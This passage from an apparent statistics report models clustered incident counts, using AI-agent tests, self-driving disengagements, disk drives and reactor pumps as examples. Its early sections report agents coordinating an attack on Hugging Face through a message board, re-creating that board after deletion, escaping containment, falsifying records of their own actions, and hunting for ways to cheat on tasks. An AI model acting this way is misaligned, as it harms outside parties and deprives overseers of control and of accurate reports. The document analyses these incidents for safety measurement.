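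The proportion of agents that joined depends just as much on the denominator. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack. METR found that more than 90% did among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. The 700 that joined were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched. If OpenAI launched 30,000, for example, the share is 2.3%, with a binomial interval of 2.2% to 2.5%.

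That narrow interval is badly misleading because it treats the 30,000 agents as independent tests of whether an agent will attack an outside company. Whether agents attacked depended almost entirely on whether a message board existed and an attack was already under way. Without the board, perhaps few or none of the 700 would have attacked Hugging Face, and if the board had lasted longer, thousands might have. The effective sample size for predicting the outcome of another evaluation is therefore close to one.

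In a public record of harm, this is better counted as one incident than as 700, since there was one victim and one connected attack. The OECD definition gives the same result because it allows a series of events to be a single incident. A developer who wants to know how readily an agent joins others that are already misbehaving needs the agent counts, and the relevant figure is the one of more than 90%. Both counts are needed, because readers given only "1" would miss the scale, while those given only "700" could assume there were 700 separate failures.

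Even the boundaries of the event are partly a choice. METR's agent counts end on 13 July because OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to that date. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had used such message boards in training since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI deleted the board and rebuilt the system, but the agents re-created the board by another method. An analyst could count the re-creation as a second event or as a continuation of the first.

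The figure of 700 also has some measurement error. In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) gives the counts as "more than" 1,200 and 700, and notes that about 10% of the activity logs were not preserved. The missing logs affect the number of agents less than the number of actions, because an agent is counted if any part of its record survives. METR traced a sample of 100 messages and estimated that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant traffic. But it relied heavily on AI models to sort the transcripts, and found errors in their work.

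### The compound Poisson model

A compound Poisson model keeps the number of events separate from their size. Suppose that the number of events N in a given amount of testing follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Each event has a random size S, such as the number of agents involved, and the sizes are independent of each other and of N. The total number of agents involved is

T = S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N

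If N is known, T has mean N·E[S] and variance N·Var(S). Averaging over N gives the mean, E[T] = λE[S]. The variance has one part from differences in size and another from the uncertain number of events:

Var(T) = λVar(S) + λ(E[S])² = λE[S²]

Dividing the variance by the mean gives a ratio of E[S²]/E[S]. The ratio is 1, as in an ordinary Poisson model, if every event involves one agent, and 700 if every event involves 700 agents. The formula holds for any distribution of event sizes with a finite variance, including the logarithmic distribution of S for the accident spells in the shell factory.

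To see how one large event can dominate an estimate, suppose that a developer's log contains 30 events with one agent each and one event with 700. The total is 730 agents. A Poisson analysis of the agents gives a standard error of √730, or 27. In the compound model, the analyst estimates λE[S²] by adding the squares of the observed sizes:

30 × 1² + 700² = 490,030

The standard error is the square root of the estimated variance, or 700, which is almost as large as the total. The large event accounts for 99.99% of that variance, and the other 30 events account for the rest.

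The effective number of events is (Σsᵢ)²/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is the size of event i. It equals the number of events when they are all the same size, and approaches 1 when one is far larger than the rest. In this log it is 730²/490,030, or 1.09, so the estimate of 730 agents has about the same relative uncertainty as a count of one. For AISI's test, treating each affected run as an event and its number of actions as its size, the effective number is between 3.9 and 9.8. If the worst run had seven actions, the effective number is about 5.3, so the 19 actions provide about as much information as five independent ones, even before allowing for connections between runs.

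The two parts of the model can have very different precision. The developer with 31 events can estimate the frequency of events fairly well (the interval for the expected number is 21 to 44), but knows almost nothing about their average size, because that average depends on one observation. Reporting "31 events, of which the largest involved 700 agents" conveys this better than any single rate per agent. Excluding the largest event as an outlier would reduce the total from 730 to 30 and remove the event that did the most damage.

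The problem also affects logs that contain no large event. Suppose that a 700-agent event happens on average once in ten evaluations, so the true average is 70 agents per evaluation. About 90% of evaluations will have no such event, giving an estimate of zero, and most of the others will have exactly one, giving an estimate ten times too high. No single evaluation can give an estimate close to the true average, however many agents it includes.

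Agents that reuse each other's material can produce large events even if each has only a modest influence. Let R be the average number of further runs that each affected run leads to. If R is below 1 and these follow-on runs have a Poisson distribution, the average event has 1/(1 − R) runs and E[S²] is 1/(1 − R)³, so the variance-to-mean ratio is

1/(1 − R)²

At R = 0.5, an event has two runs on average and the ratio is 4. At R = 0.9, it has ten runs on average and the ratio is 100. When R is above 1, an event can keep growing until someone stops it or no more agents are available. METR found more than 50 agents on the message board within a few hours of the first message, which suggests that R was above 1 at that stage.

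In such a case, the size of an event depends on how many agents are running at once. An evaluation with 50 agents cannot have an event involving 700. This differs from the usual assumption that more exposure brings more events but does not change their size. A developer who moves from many small tests to one large test may see fewer but much larger events, so event sizes from the small tests are not a reliable guide to the damage in the large one.

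### Grouping incidents by failure mode

An analyst can also group incidents by failure mode (the kind of thing that went wrong) instead of by event. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses this grouping to decide when a developer has tested a system enough. It assumes that the developer can fix or plan for known failure modes, so it estimates the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure.

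Their procedure needs two decisions about each session: whether it contains a failure, and whether that failure is new. They offer three ways to decide the second:

- The developer has a fixed list of failure modes, and a failure is new if its category has not come up before.
- The developer fixes failures as they appear, and a failure is new if the existing fixes would not prevent it.
- The developer measures how similar failures are, and a failure is new if it does not closely resemble an earlier one.

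Any rule for deciding whether a failure is new must never count an exact repeat of an earlier output as new, and adding failures to the record must never turn a familiar failure into a new one.

The Good–Turing estimator is the traditional way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It was first used for problems such as the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will be an unfamiliar species. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations, so the estimate can depend heavily on how failures are grouped into kinds. If the nine affected Mythos 5 runs each showed a different failure mode, the estimated chance of a new one in the next run would be 9/43, or 21%. If all nine showed the same failure mode, the estimate would be zero.

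A developer therefore needs an upper limit as well as an estimate. After 299 independent sessions with no failures, a developer who checks only once can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1%. But a developer who checks after every session and stops at the first favourable result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues construct an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks, though it requires a longer test in this simple case. On a set of real coding-agent sessions, their limit was tighter than limits based on the Good–Turing estimator.

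Repeats of a known failure do not raise this upper limit, so one large event cannot dominate it as it dominates an average rate. If 700 agents fail in a way that the same fix would prevent, they add one failure mode. The method is therefore useful for deciding whether to keep looking for new problems, but it does not estimate how many people a known problem will affect if the fix fails. It also assumes the sessions are independent draws from the tasks the system will meet in use. Agents that share a message board break that assumption, because one discovery can make the same failure appear in hundreds of later sessions, leaving other failures less chance to appear.

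Grouping by the available fix is partly subjective because it depends on how broadly the developer describes the fix. If the fix for the Hugging Face attack is to delete one message board, the board that agents re-created by another method counts as a new failure mode, but it counts as the same one if the fix is to cut off all communication between agents. One event can also contain several failure modes. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, which is a different failure from attacking an outside company and needs a different fix.

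The same choice arises when people add up incidents from several companies. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes a test by Irregular, an outside testing firm, in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website, and closely compares it with an earlier Anthropic case. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents got out of containment in the Hugging Face case, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI allowed access on purpose. An analyst who groups these incidents by how the agents reached the internet would count three failure modes. Martin also said that the common failure was a lack of monitoring, so an analyst who groups them by that cause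 would count only one.

### Why neither case gives a rate for ordinary use

Both tests used weaker safeguards than the public versions of the models have. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' maximum capabilities. OpenAI had switched off the same kind of filter for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates that this model made up only about 5% of the attacking agents, and nearly all the rest were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

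The tasks were unusual too. The ExploitGym paper estimates that about 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the intended method, and METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received such a task by accident. Few customers give an agent an impossible hacking task and leave it running for a day and a half, so multiplying AISI's 8.2% by the number of agent sessions in ordinary use would not give a meaningful estimate of incidents. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

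The figures are not an upper limit for ordinary use either. Public filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but ordinary use includes far more sessions and many tasks that neither test included.

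## California self-driving records and public incident databases

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. Unlike the agent tests of July 2026, these records cover long periods of use with a known exposure, so an analyst can estimate the disengagement rate and check whether it is falling. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted a Poisson model to 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported between December 2017 and November 2019.

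For company m in month t, with x_mt miles driven, the expected count is

μ_mt = x_mt × exp(α_m + β_m t)

The expected count doubles if the mileage doubles, and the rate per mile changes by a factor of e^β each month. A slope β of −0.021 is a fall of about 2% a month. In the table below, the mileages and all the Poisson errors except Waymo's are worked out from the published figures:

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | φ | Slope β | Poisson error | Quasi-Poisson error |
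|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate, about a seventh of Zoox's.

### Pearson's φ and quasi-Poisson errors

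Pearson's φ compares the scatter of the monthly counts around the fitted curve with the scatter that a Poisson model predicts. If y is a month's count, μ̂ its fitted value, n the number of months and p the number of fitted parameters, then

φ = [1/(n − p)] × Σ (y − μ̂)² / μ̂

Under a Poisson model, the squared deviation (y − μ)² averages μ, so each term (y − μ)²/μ averages about 1 and φ should be close to 1. Dividing by n − p instead of n corrects for fitting the curve to the same counts, which makes the deviations slightly too small.

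For example, suppose a fleet has 50 disengagements in 500,000 miles over five months, and the model assumes a constant rate of 0.1 per 1,000 miles:

| Miles | Expected | Observed | (y − μ̂)²/μ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 7 | 0.9 |
| 150,000 | 15 | 12 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 13 | 0.9 |

The last column adds up to 7.8. There is one fitted parameter, the rate, so φ = 7.8/4 = 1.95.

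A quasi-Poisson analysis assumes that every count has variance φμ instead of μ. The fitted slope and intercept are the values that make Σ(y − μ) and Σt(y − μ) both zero. Since φ appears in neither equation, the estimates are the same as in a Poisson fit. Their variance is φ times as large, so the standard errors grow by a factor of √φ. In the example, √φ is 1.40, and the 95% interval for the rate widens from 0.072–0.128 to 0.061–0.139 per 1,000 miles.

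Estimates of φ also have chance error. With 24 months and two parameters, a true Poisson process would give a φ between 0.50 and 1.67 about 95% of the time. The values for Cruise and Zoox are well inside that range, while Waymo's 2.03 is clearly above it. Pony AI's 2.99 is less reliable than it looks, because the company had only 43 disengagements over two years, fewer than two a month. If the model expects 0.2 in some month and two occur, that month alone adds 16.2 to the sum used to calculate φ, about a quarter of the total for Pony AI.

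### Waymo's apparent improvement

Pan and colleagues call Waymo's slope weakly negative under the Poisson model. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.043 to 0.001, which over 24 months means anything from a 64% fall in the rate to a 1% rise. The quasi-Poisson correction widens the interval to −0.052 to 0.010, or anything from a 72% fall to a 28% rise. The evidence for a decline was already weak before the correction, which raised the p-value from about 0.06 to about 0.19, so chance could easily explain the slope. Pan and colleagues recommend that a program owner in this position keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The slopes for Cruise and Pony AI remain clearly negative after the correction.

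Zoox's slope is close to zero, but its record is too short to rule out a substantial trend in either direction. Partial pooling would let an analyst supplement that record with the other companies' records.

A poorly chosen curve raises φ even if the incidents are independent. If Waymo's rate had risen for a year and then fallen, for example, a model with one constant slope would treat both movements as scatter. The correction assumes that the months are independent, but a software fault or a difficult route may affect several in a row. If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.3 that fades steadily with distance, the variance of a slope estimated from a long record is nearly twice what the correction gives. Pan and colleagues mention generalised estimating equations, which allow for such correlation.

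### Quasi-Poisson and negative binomial variance

Pan and colleagues also name the negative binomial model as an alternative but report only quasi-Poisson fits. The two make different assumptions about busy months. Quasi-Poisson variance is φμ, while negative binomial variance is μ + μ²/k. Waymo averaged 9.3 disengagements a month, and a k of about 9.1 gives the same variance as φ = 2.03 at that average. Away from the average they diverge:

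| Expected disengagements in the month | Quasi-Poisson variance | Negative binomial variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| 9.3 | 19 | 19 |
| 30 | 61 | 129 |

The quasi-Poisson assumption suits disengagements that come in small bursts, such as three in one afternoon at the same roadworks. More driving brings more bursts of the same typical size, so the count varies less relative to its expected value. The negative binomial suits causes that raise or lower the rate for the whole month, such as heavy rain or a bad software release, because more driving within the month does not average them out. With k = 9.1, the standard deviation of a month's count is at least 33% of its expected value, however many miles the fleet drives.

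The choice between the quasi-Poisson and negative binomial models can also change the slope itself. A month with 30 expected disengagements has ten times the weight of a month with three in the quasi-Poisson fit, but only about three times the weight in the negative binomial fit. Plotting the squared deviations against the fitted counts can show which variance assumption fits better, though 24 months is a short record for this.

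Neither model identifies the cause of the clustering. Pan and colleagues point out that quasi-Poisson inference rescales the variance without explaining it, and they suggest clustered months, changes in the fleet and the mix of routes as possible causes. The quasi-Poisson model also doesn't specify a full probability distribution, so it can't give the probability of a month with no disengagements. The negative binomial can, but the shell-factory records showed that several mechanisms lead to the same distribution. To tell these mechanisms apart, an analyst needs the route, software version and circumstances of each disengagement.

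### What a disengagement measures

These records are old and Cruise has left the market, so they are of little use for understanding current robotaxis. Mengesha and colleagues cite a February 2026 post in which Waymo claims more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, over 70 times its mileage in this analysis.

The number of disengagements depends partly on the test driver, because a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. The count also misses dangerous behavior by the car when the driver fails to react. Differences in disengagement rates between companies, and a falling rate within one company, may therefore be partly due to the drivers. Pan and colleagues advise against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe, unless the model includes severity. They also note that monthly company totals don't show differences between individual cars.

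### One software fault in many cars

Cars in one fleet can fail together because they run the same software. By 20 November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases that school year of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children, or about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Education Week (2026) reports nine cases in Atlanta since May 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo identified a software issue that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and later filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles.

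Counting violations per car could miss this clustering. If Waymo had 200 cars in Austin and each of the 19 violations involved a different car, the variance-to-mean ratio across cars would be 0.9, which shows no overdispersion. But the cars are not 200 independent tests of how the next software version will behave around school buses.

Suppose a fleet's expected count is 19 violations in a school term, and the violation rates of different software versions follow a gamma distribution with k = 2. If the fleet uses a single version all term, the count has a standard deviation of 14, compared with 4.4 under a Poisson model. If it uses five unrelated versions for equal periods, the standard deviation is 7.4. Adding cars that run the same version does not reduce the uncertainty about that version's rate relative to others. Successive versions share much of their code, so five releases reduce the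 uncertainty less than five unrelated versions would.

A single update can fix a fault that every car shares, but it is hard to tell whether this update did. Education Week reports that Austin had documented 23 violations by late January, four more than in the November letter. If holidays left about six school weeks in between, the rate fell from 1.5 violations a week to about 0.7. Even under a Poisson model, a drop at least that large would occur about 10% of the time if the underlying rate had not changed.

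Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing, in which "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. That alone does not show that the update failed, because most violations could come after an update that halved the rate. For example, 13 school weeks at 1.5 violations a week before the update would produce about 20, and 30 weeks at 0.7 after it would produce 21. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses the cars encountered in each period.

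Remote assistance, like software, is shared across a fleet, so a badly trained team of assistants could cause errors in many cars. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an error by one assistant. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so violations by ordinary drivers can also cluster, in this case by bus stop.

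Austin's count is fairly complete because its buses carry cameras. In a city without them, the same fault might never appear in any record.

### Mandatory records and press reports

For most AI systems, the public record of incidents consists of what journalists report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tested how well this kind of record reflects mandatory reports by comparing two sources on self-driving incidents. One was the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, and the other was the collision reports that companies must send to California's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days.

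The comparison assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion" or "Endemic Mitigated", according to the level and trend of the counts. The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, while chance would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's κ measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the sources achieved:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The monthly counts themselves had a correlation of 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

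The method exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months that the paper counts, so those months went into a "No Evidenced Occurrence" phase that the mandatory record never entered. With 46 certain mismatches, κ could not have exceeded 0.40. (The stated period, January 2019 to February 2025, is also only 74 months long, so the exact figures need checking.)

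Small counts limit the correlation too. The database's monthly counts have a variance of 0.75. If Poisson noise accounts for 0.62 of that, an amount equal to the mean count, only 0.13 remains for real changes. The counts could then have a correlation of at most about 0.42 with the true crash rate, even if they followed it perfectly apart from this noise. The observed correlation of 0.123 is low even compared with that limit.

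The two sources diverged most clearly after Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, following an incident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's mandatory collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero, but self-driving incidents in the press-based database rose slightly over the next six months. The rise was well within chance, but an analyst using only the press-based database would have seen no sign that one of the two companies with the most collisions had stopped driving.

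Dividing press counts by official mileage does not give a reliable incident rate. The AI Incident Database has 39 self-driving incidents from December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. This gives 1.67 incidents per million miles, with an exact Poisson interval of 1.2 to 2.3. The interval does not account for the incidents that happened in other states or the many minor collisions that journalists missed.

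### Overdispersion that comes from reporting

Press-based counts can be overdispersed even if the incidents are independent. One reason is that a single incident can produce many reports. The AI Incident Database links 565 reports to 75 self-driving incidents, or about 7.5 per incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* gives a variance of 12 to 14 times the mean, apparently for counts by report date. Counting each incident once, in the month it happened, reduces the ratio to 1.2.

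The compound Poisson model explains most of this gap. If every incident had exactly 7.5 reports, all in the same month, the ratio would be 7.5. A ratio of 12 to 14 requires the number of reports to vary between incidents, with a standard deviation of roughly six or seven, and this extra variance comes entirely from uneven coverage rather than from the cars.

Removing duplicates can change a trend as well as its uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor automatically groups articles within a four-day window, so it may count coverage of a lawsuit months after a death as a separate incident.

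Bursts of media attention have a different effect, because they raise the chance that journalists report any incident at all. Suppose that a constant hazard produces a Poisson number of incidents with mean μ each month, and that the press reports a share q of them. If q varies from month to month with mean q̄, the reported count has

variance = μq̄ + μ² Var(q)

Suppose incidents average 40 a month, and the press normally reports 5% of them but reports 25% in one month out of ten, after a widely publicised crash. The reported counts then have a mean of 2.8 and a variance of 8.6, a variance-to-mean ratio of 3.1, even though the hazard never changes. The excess variance grows with the square of the mean, so a negative binomial model would fit well and could mislead an analyst into thinking that the hazard varied.

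*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tried to separate attention from danger for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people. Its Poisson model gave a φ of 1.85, which the paper attributes to single cases, such as the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024, that set off worldwide coverage. Its negative binomial model included Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of attention. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, but the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

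That p-value is probably too high. A dispersion of 0.5 (k = 2) fitted better, but the model used 1.5 (k = 0.67) because the smaller value left too little variation for a later step that looked for turning points. The resulting Pearson ratio was 0.48, which means the counts had about half the scatter the model implied. Rescaling the standard error by √0.48 would lower the p-value to roughly 0.03. Allowing for too much overdispersion can therefore hide a real effect.

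The self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the record, but random delays alone do not cause overdispersion. If incidents follow a Poisson process with a constant rate and each is delayed independently, their entry dates also follow a Poisson process. Delays cause overdispersion when they lead to many incidents being entered together. Suppose incidents follow a Poisson process averaging two a month, but an editor enters each quarter's incidents in its last month. The monthly counts of entries then have a mean of 2 and a variance of 10.

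Database staffing can have the same effect over longer periods. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a dip in the AI Incident Database's 2022 intake to limited data collection rather than fewer incidents. The paper is a student project and was not peer reviewed.

Correcting for reporting delays also adds variance. Counts for recent months are always too low because some incidents are not yet in the database, so analysts scale them up. For deepfakes, the adjustment multiplied the most recent month's count by as much as 5. Multiplying a Poisson count by 5 multiplies its mean by 5 and its variance by 25, which gives a variance-to-mean ratio of 5. An analyst who treats the adjusted figure as an ordinary Poisson count will be far too confident about the latest month.

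The date used to count incidents can reverse the trend. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, self-driving incidents rose by about 44% every 37 months (95% interval 11% to 87%) when counted by the month they happened, but declined when counted by report date. Neither trend measures the change in risk per mile, because mileage is missing for most of the period.

Press reporting can also hide real clustering. If the press reports a random sample of crashes, the record loses much of their clustering, as a small random sample of chatbot conversations does. If it reported one crash in ten, a true variance-to-mean ratio of 3 would appear as 1.2, which is the ratio for self-driving incidents by month. That nearly Poisson record is therefore weak evidence that the crashes were independent. A φ estimated from press reports should not be used to set the margin of error for a fleet's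 own crash log.

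## Disk drives and reactors: pooling units that fail at different rates

A developer with a hundred deployments usually has plenty of data on a few of them and very little on the rest. Companies that run large numbers of disk drives have the same problem. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, analysed 13 years of daily records from Backblaze, a cloud-storage company. The records cover 31,881 failures among 504,624 drives of 99 models. A drive counts as failed if Backblaze removed it because it had broken or seemed likely to. Among models with at least 500 drive-years of use, the worst failed at about 95 times the rate of the best, after adjusting for age.

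### Three ways to estimate 99 rates

Complete pooling assumes that every drive has the same failure rate. Backblaze's fleet had 31,881 failures in 2.02 million drive-years, or 1.6% a year. This figure is very precise, but it is wrong for most drive models and depends on which models Backblaze bought.

With no pooling, each drive model's failure rate is estimated only from its own record. This works for a drive model with thousands of failures, but one with 2 failures in its first 100 drive-years has an estimated rate of 2% a year, with an exact Poisson interval of 0.2% to 7.2%. A drive model with no failures yet has an estimated rate of zero, and one that Backblaze has not yet bought has no estimate.

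Partial pooling treats the 99 rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the drives. The estimate for each drive model then combines that model's own record with the distribution, giving the record more weight as the model's exposure grows.

### The gamma posterior

Amer and Long give each drive model a multiplier Z on a common curve of failure risk against age. Let M be the number of failures that the curve predicts for a drive model's exposure if Z = 1, and let D be the number that occurred. Before any failures, Z has a gamma distribution with mean μ and shape parameter k, whose density is proportional to

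z^(k−1) e^(−kz/μ)

Given Z = z, the count D is Poisson with mean zM, so its probability is proportional to z^D e^(−zM). Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the distribution of Z after seeing the record:

z^(k+D−1) e^(−z(k/μ + M))

This is another gamma distribution, with mean

(k + D) / (k/μ + M)

The same formula gave the forecasts for the shell workers. The mean is a weighted average of μ and the drive model's own ratio D/M, and the weight on its own ratio is M/(M + k/μ). Amer and Long estimate k at about 1.32. With μ = 1, the common distribution therefore counts for as much as a record of 1.32 failures where 1.32 were expected. Their example compares two drive models that have both failed at twice the expected rate:

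| | Little use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected | 1 | 100 |
| Failures observed | 2 | 200 |
| Own ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Weight on own ratio | 43% | 99% |
| Partially pooled multiplier | 1.43 | 1.99 |
| 95% interval | 0.33 to 3.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

Bad luck could easily produce two failures instead of one, so the first estimate moves more than halfway back to the average. The second estimate hardly moves, because bad luck is very unlikely to produce 200 failures instead of 100.

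The prior mean μ can differ between drive models. Amer and Long predict it from manufacturer, capacity, year of introduction and whether the drive contains helium, so the estimate for a new drive model starts from the rate of similar ones. Using these attributes reduces the variance of the multipliers around their predicted means by 60%.

### Forecasts for later years

To test the method, Amer and Long fitted their models to the records up to the end of one year and forecast the failures of the next, for nine test periods from 2018 to the first half of 2026. They used each period's actual exposure, so the forecasts did not have to predict how many drives Backblaze would run. The log score below is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the counts that occurred, so a number closer to zero is better:

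| Forecast | Predicted ÷ observed failures | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's rate for every drive | 1.01 | −34,168 |
| One age curve for every drive | 1.36 | −34,060 |
| Partial pooling, expected count only | 0.99 | −31,491 |
| Partial pooling, full distribution | 0.99 | −29,446 |

Partial pooling beat the single age curve in eight of the nine periods. The single curve forecast too many failures because the unreliable drive models of the early fleet still influenced it. Using the full distribution of each multiplier, rather than just its mean, improved the score by about another 2,000. The ratio of 0.99 makes the method look more accurate than it was, because errors in different years cancelled out. The method forecast 2.35 times too many failures in 2020 and 31% too few in 2023.

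Letting drive models differ more from one another could produce badly wrong forecasts. One version gave every drive model its own wear-out exponent, which sets how steeply risk rises with age. It forecast 4.47 million failures for 2019 in a fleet of about 110,000 drives. Nearly all of the predicted failures were for one Toshiba drive model, which had eight failures in the earlier data and nine in 2019.

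Even with partial pooling, the intervals were far too narrow. Among drive models with at least five expected failures, the nominal 95% intervals contained the actual yearly count only 47% of the time. Partial pooling allows for differences between drive models but holds each one's relative rate constant, and the actual relative rates changed from year to year. Amer and Long therefore added a random multiplier for each drive model in each year and a changing rate for the whole fleet, and coverage rose to 94%. For a drive model with 100 expected failures, the fitted yearly multiplier alone raises the standard deviation of the count from 10 to about 43.

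### Reactor safety and the two-stage method

Safety analysts needed partial pooling for nuclear reactors because serious failures are rare at any one plant. A plant may run for ten years without losing its main cooling water, but an analyst cannot put that risk at zero. Other plants have lost theirs, though they differ in design and maintenance. In 1983 the risk analyst Stan Kaplan published a two-stage Bayesian method for this problem. The first stage uses the other plants' records to estimate the distribution of rates across plants. The second uses that distribution as the prior and updates it with the plant's own record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later published *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), which gives guidance on estimating such rates and includes a chapter on combining data from different sources.

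The calculation works the same way for parts within a plant. A well-known data set, which Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh analysed in 1987, covers ten pumps at the Farley nuclear plant in Alabama. The pumps had 75 failures in about 350,000 hours. Fitting a gamma distribution to the ten rates by maximum likelihood gives k = 0.82 and a mean of 0.65 failures per 1,000 hours. Six of the pumps show how far the estimates move:

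| Pump | Hours (thousands) | Failures | Own rate per 1,000 hours | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 125.8 | 14 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 31.4 | 19 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 4 | 1.91 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 22 | 2.10 | 1.94 |

Pumps 9 and 10 have similar failure rates when calculated separately, but pooling lowers the estimate for pump 9 three times as much because that pump had only four failures.

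Complete pooling gives a rate of 75/350, or 0.21 per 1,000 hours, with a Poisson interval of 0.17 to 0.27. No individual pump has a rate inside that interval. The gamma mean is three times as high because it weights every pump equally, and the pumps with the most hours had the lowest rates. The fitted distribution gives a 95% range of about 0.01 to 2.6 for the rate of an eleventh pump.

### Users, integrations, prompts and model versions

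AI incidents have several overlapping groups instead of one. Users usually belong to one integration, which statisticians call nesting. Prompts are not nested, because the same jailbreak can appear in many integrations. A new version of the AI model may reach all of them. One way to represent this is to add up the effects on the logarithm of the rate. For user u of integration i, who sends a prompt of type q to version v,

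log λ = β + a_i + b_u + c_q + d_v

where β sets the average level, and a, b, c and d are the effects of the integration, user, prompt type and version. The effects of each kind come from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.75 gives the rates the same relative spread as a gamma distribution with k = 1.32. A standard deviation near zero for the prompts would mean that the kind of prompt hardly matters.

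Nesting changes the forecast for an individual user. Suppose the average rate is 0.2 incidents per 1,000 sessions, and one integration has had 30 incidents in 50,000 sessions, spread over many users. With k = 1.32 between integrations, its estimated rate is 0.55 per 1,000. If k is 0.5 between users of the same integration, a user there with 2 incidents in 100 sessions has an estimated rate of 2.5 per 1,000. A user with the same record in an average integration has an estimated rate of about 1.0 per 1,000. Both estimates are far below the user's observed rate of 20 per 1,000.

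An analyst can separate the effects only if the log contains enough variety. If a travel agency's software adds the same instructions to every request and no other integration uses them, the analyst can't tell whether the instructions or the agency's customers cause the incidents. Trying the instructions in a second integration would help. Similarly, if every integration moves to a new version on the same day, a rise in incidents could come from the version or from something else that happened that week. Amer and Long could not clearly separate wear from bad years in a single drive model, largely because Backblaze had installed the drives of that model within a year or two. A developer can avoid the problem by moving integrations to the new version at different times.

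The model still assumes that incidents are independent once the rates are known, so it would not describe agents that copy each other's attacks, as happened in the July 2026 tests.

### HiBayES

The UK's AI Security Institute built a software framework for hierarchical analysis of AI tests, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe with three examples. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The number of correct answers in each domain is binomial with probability p_j, and

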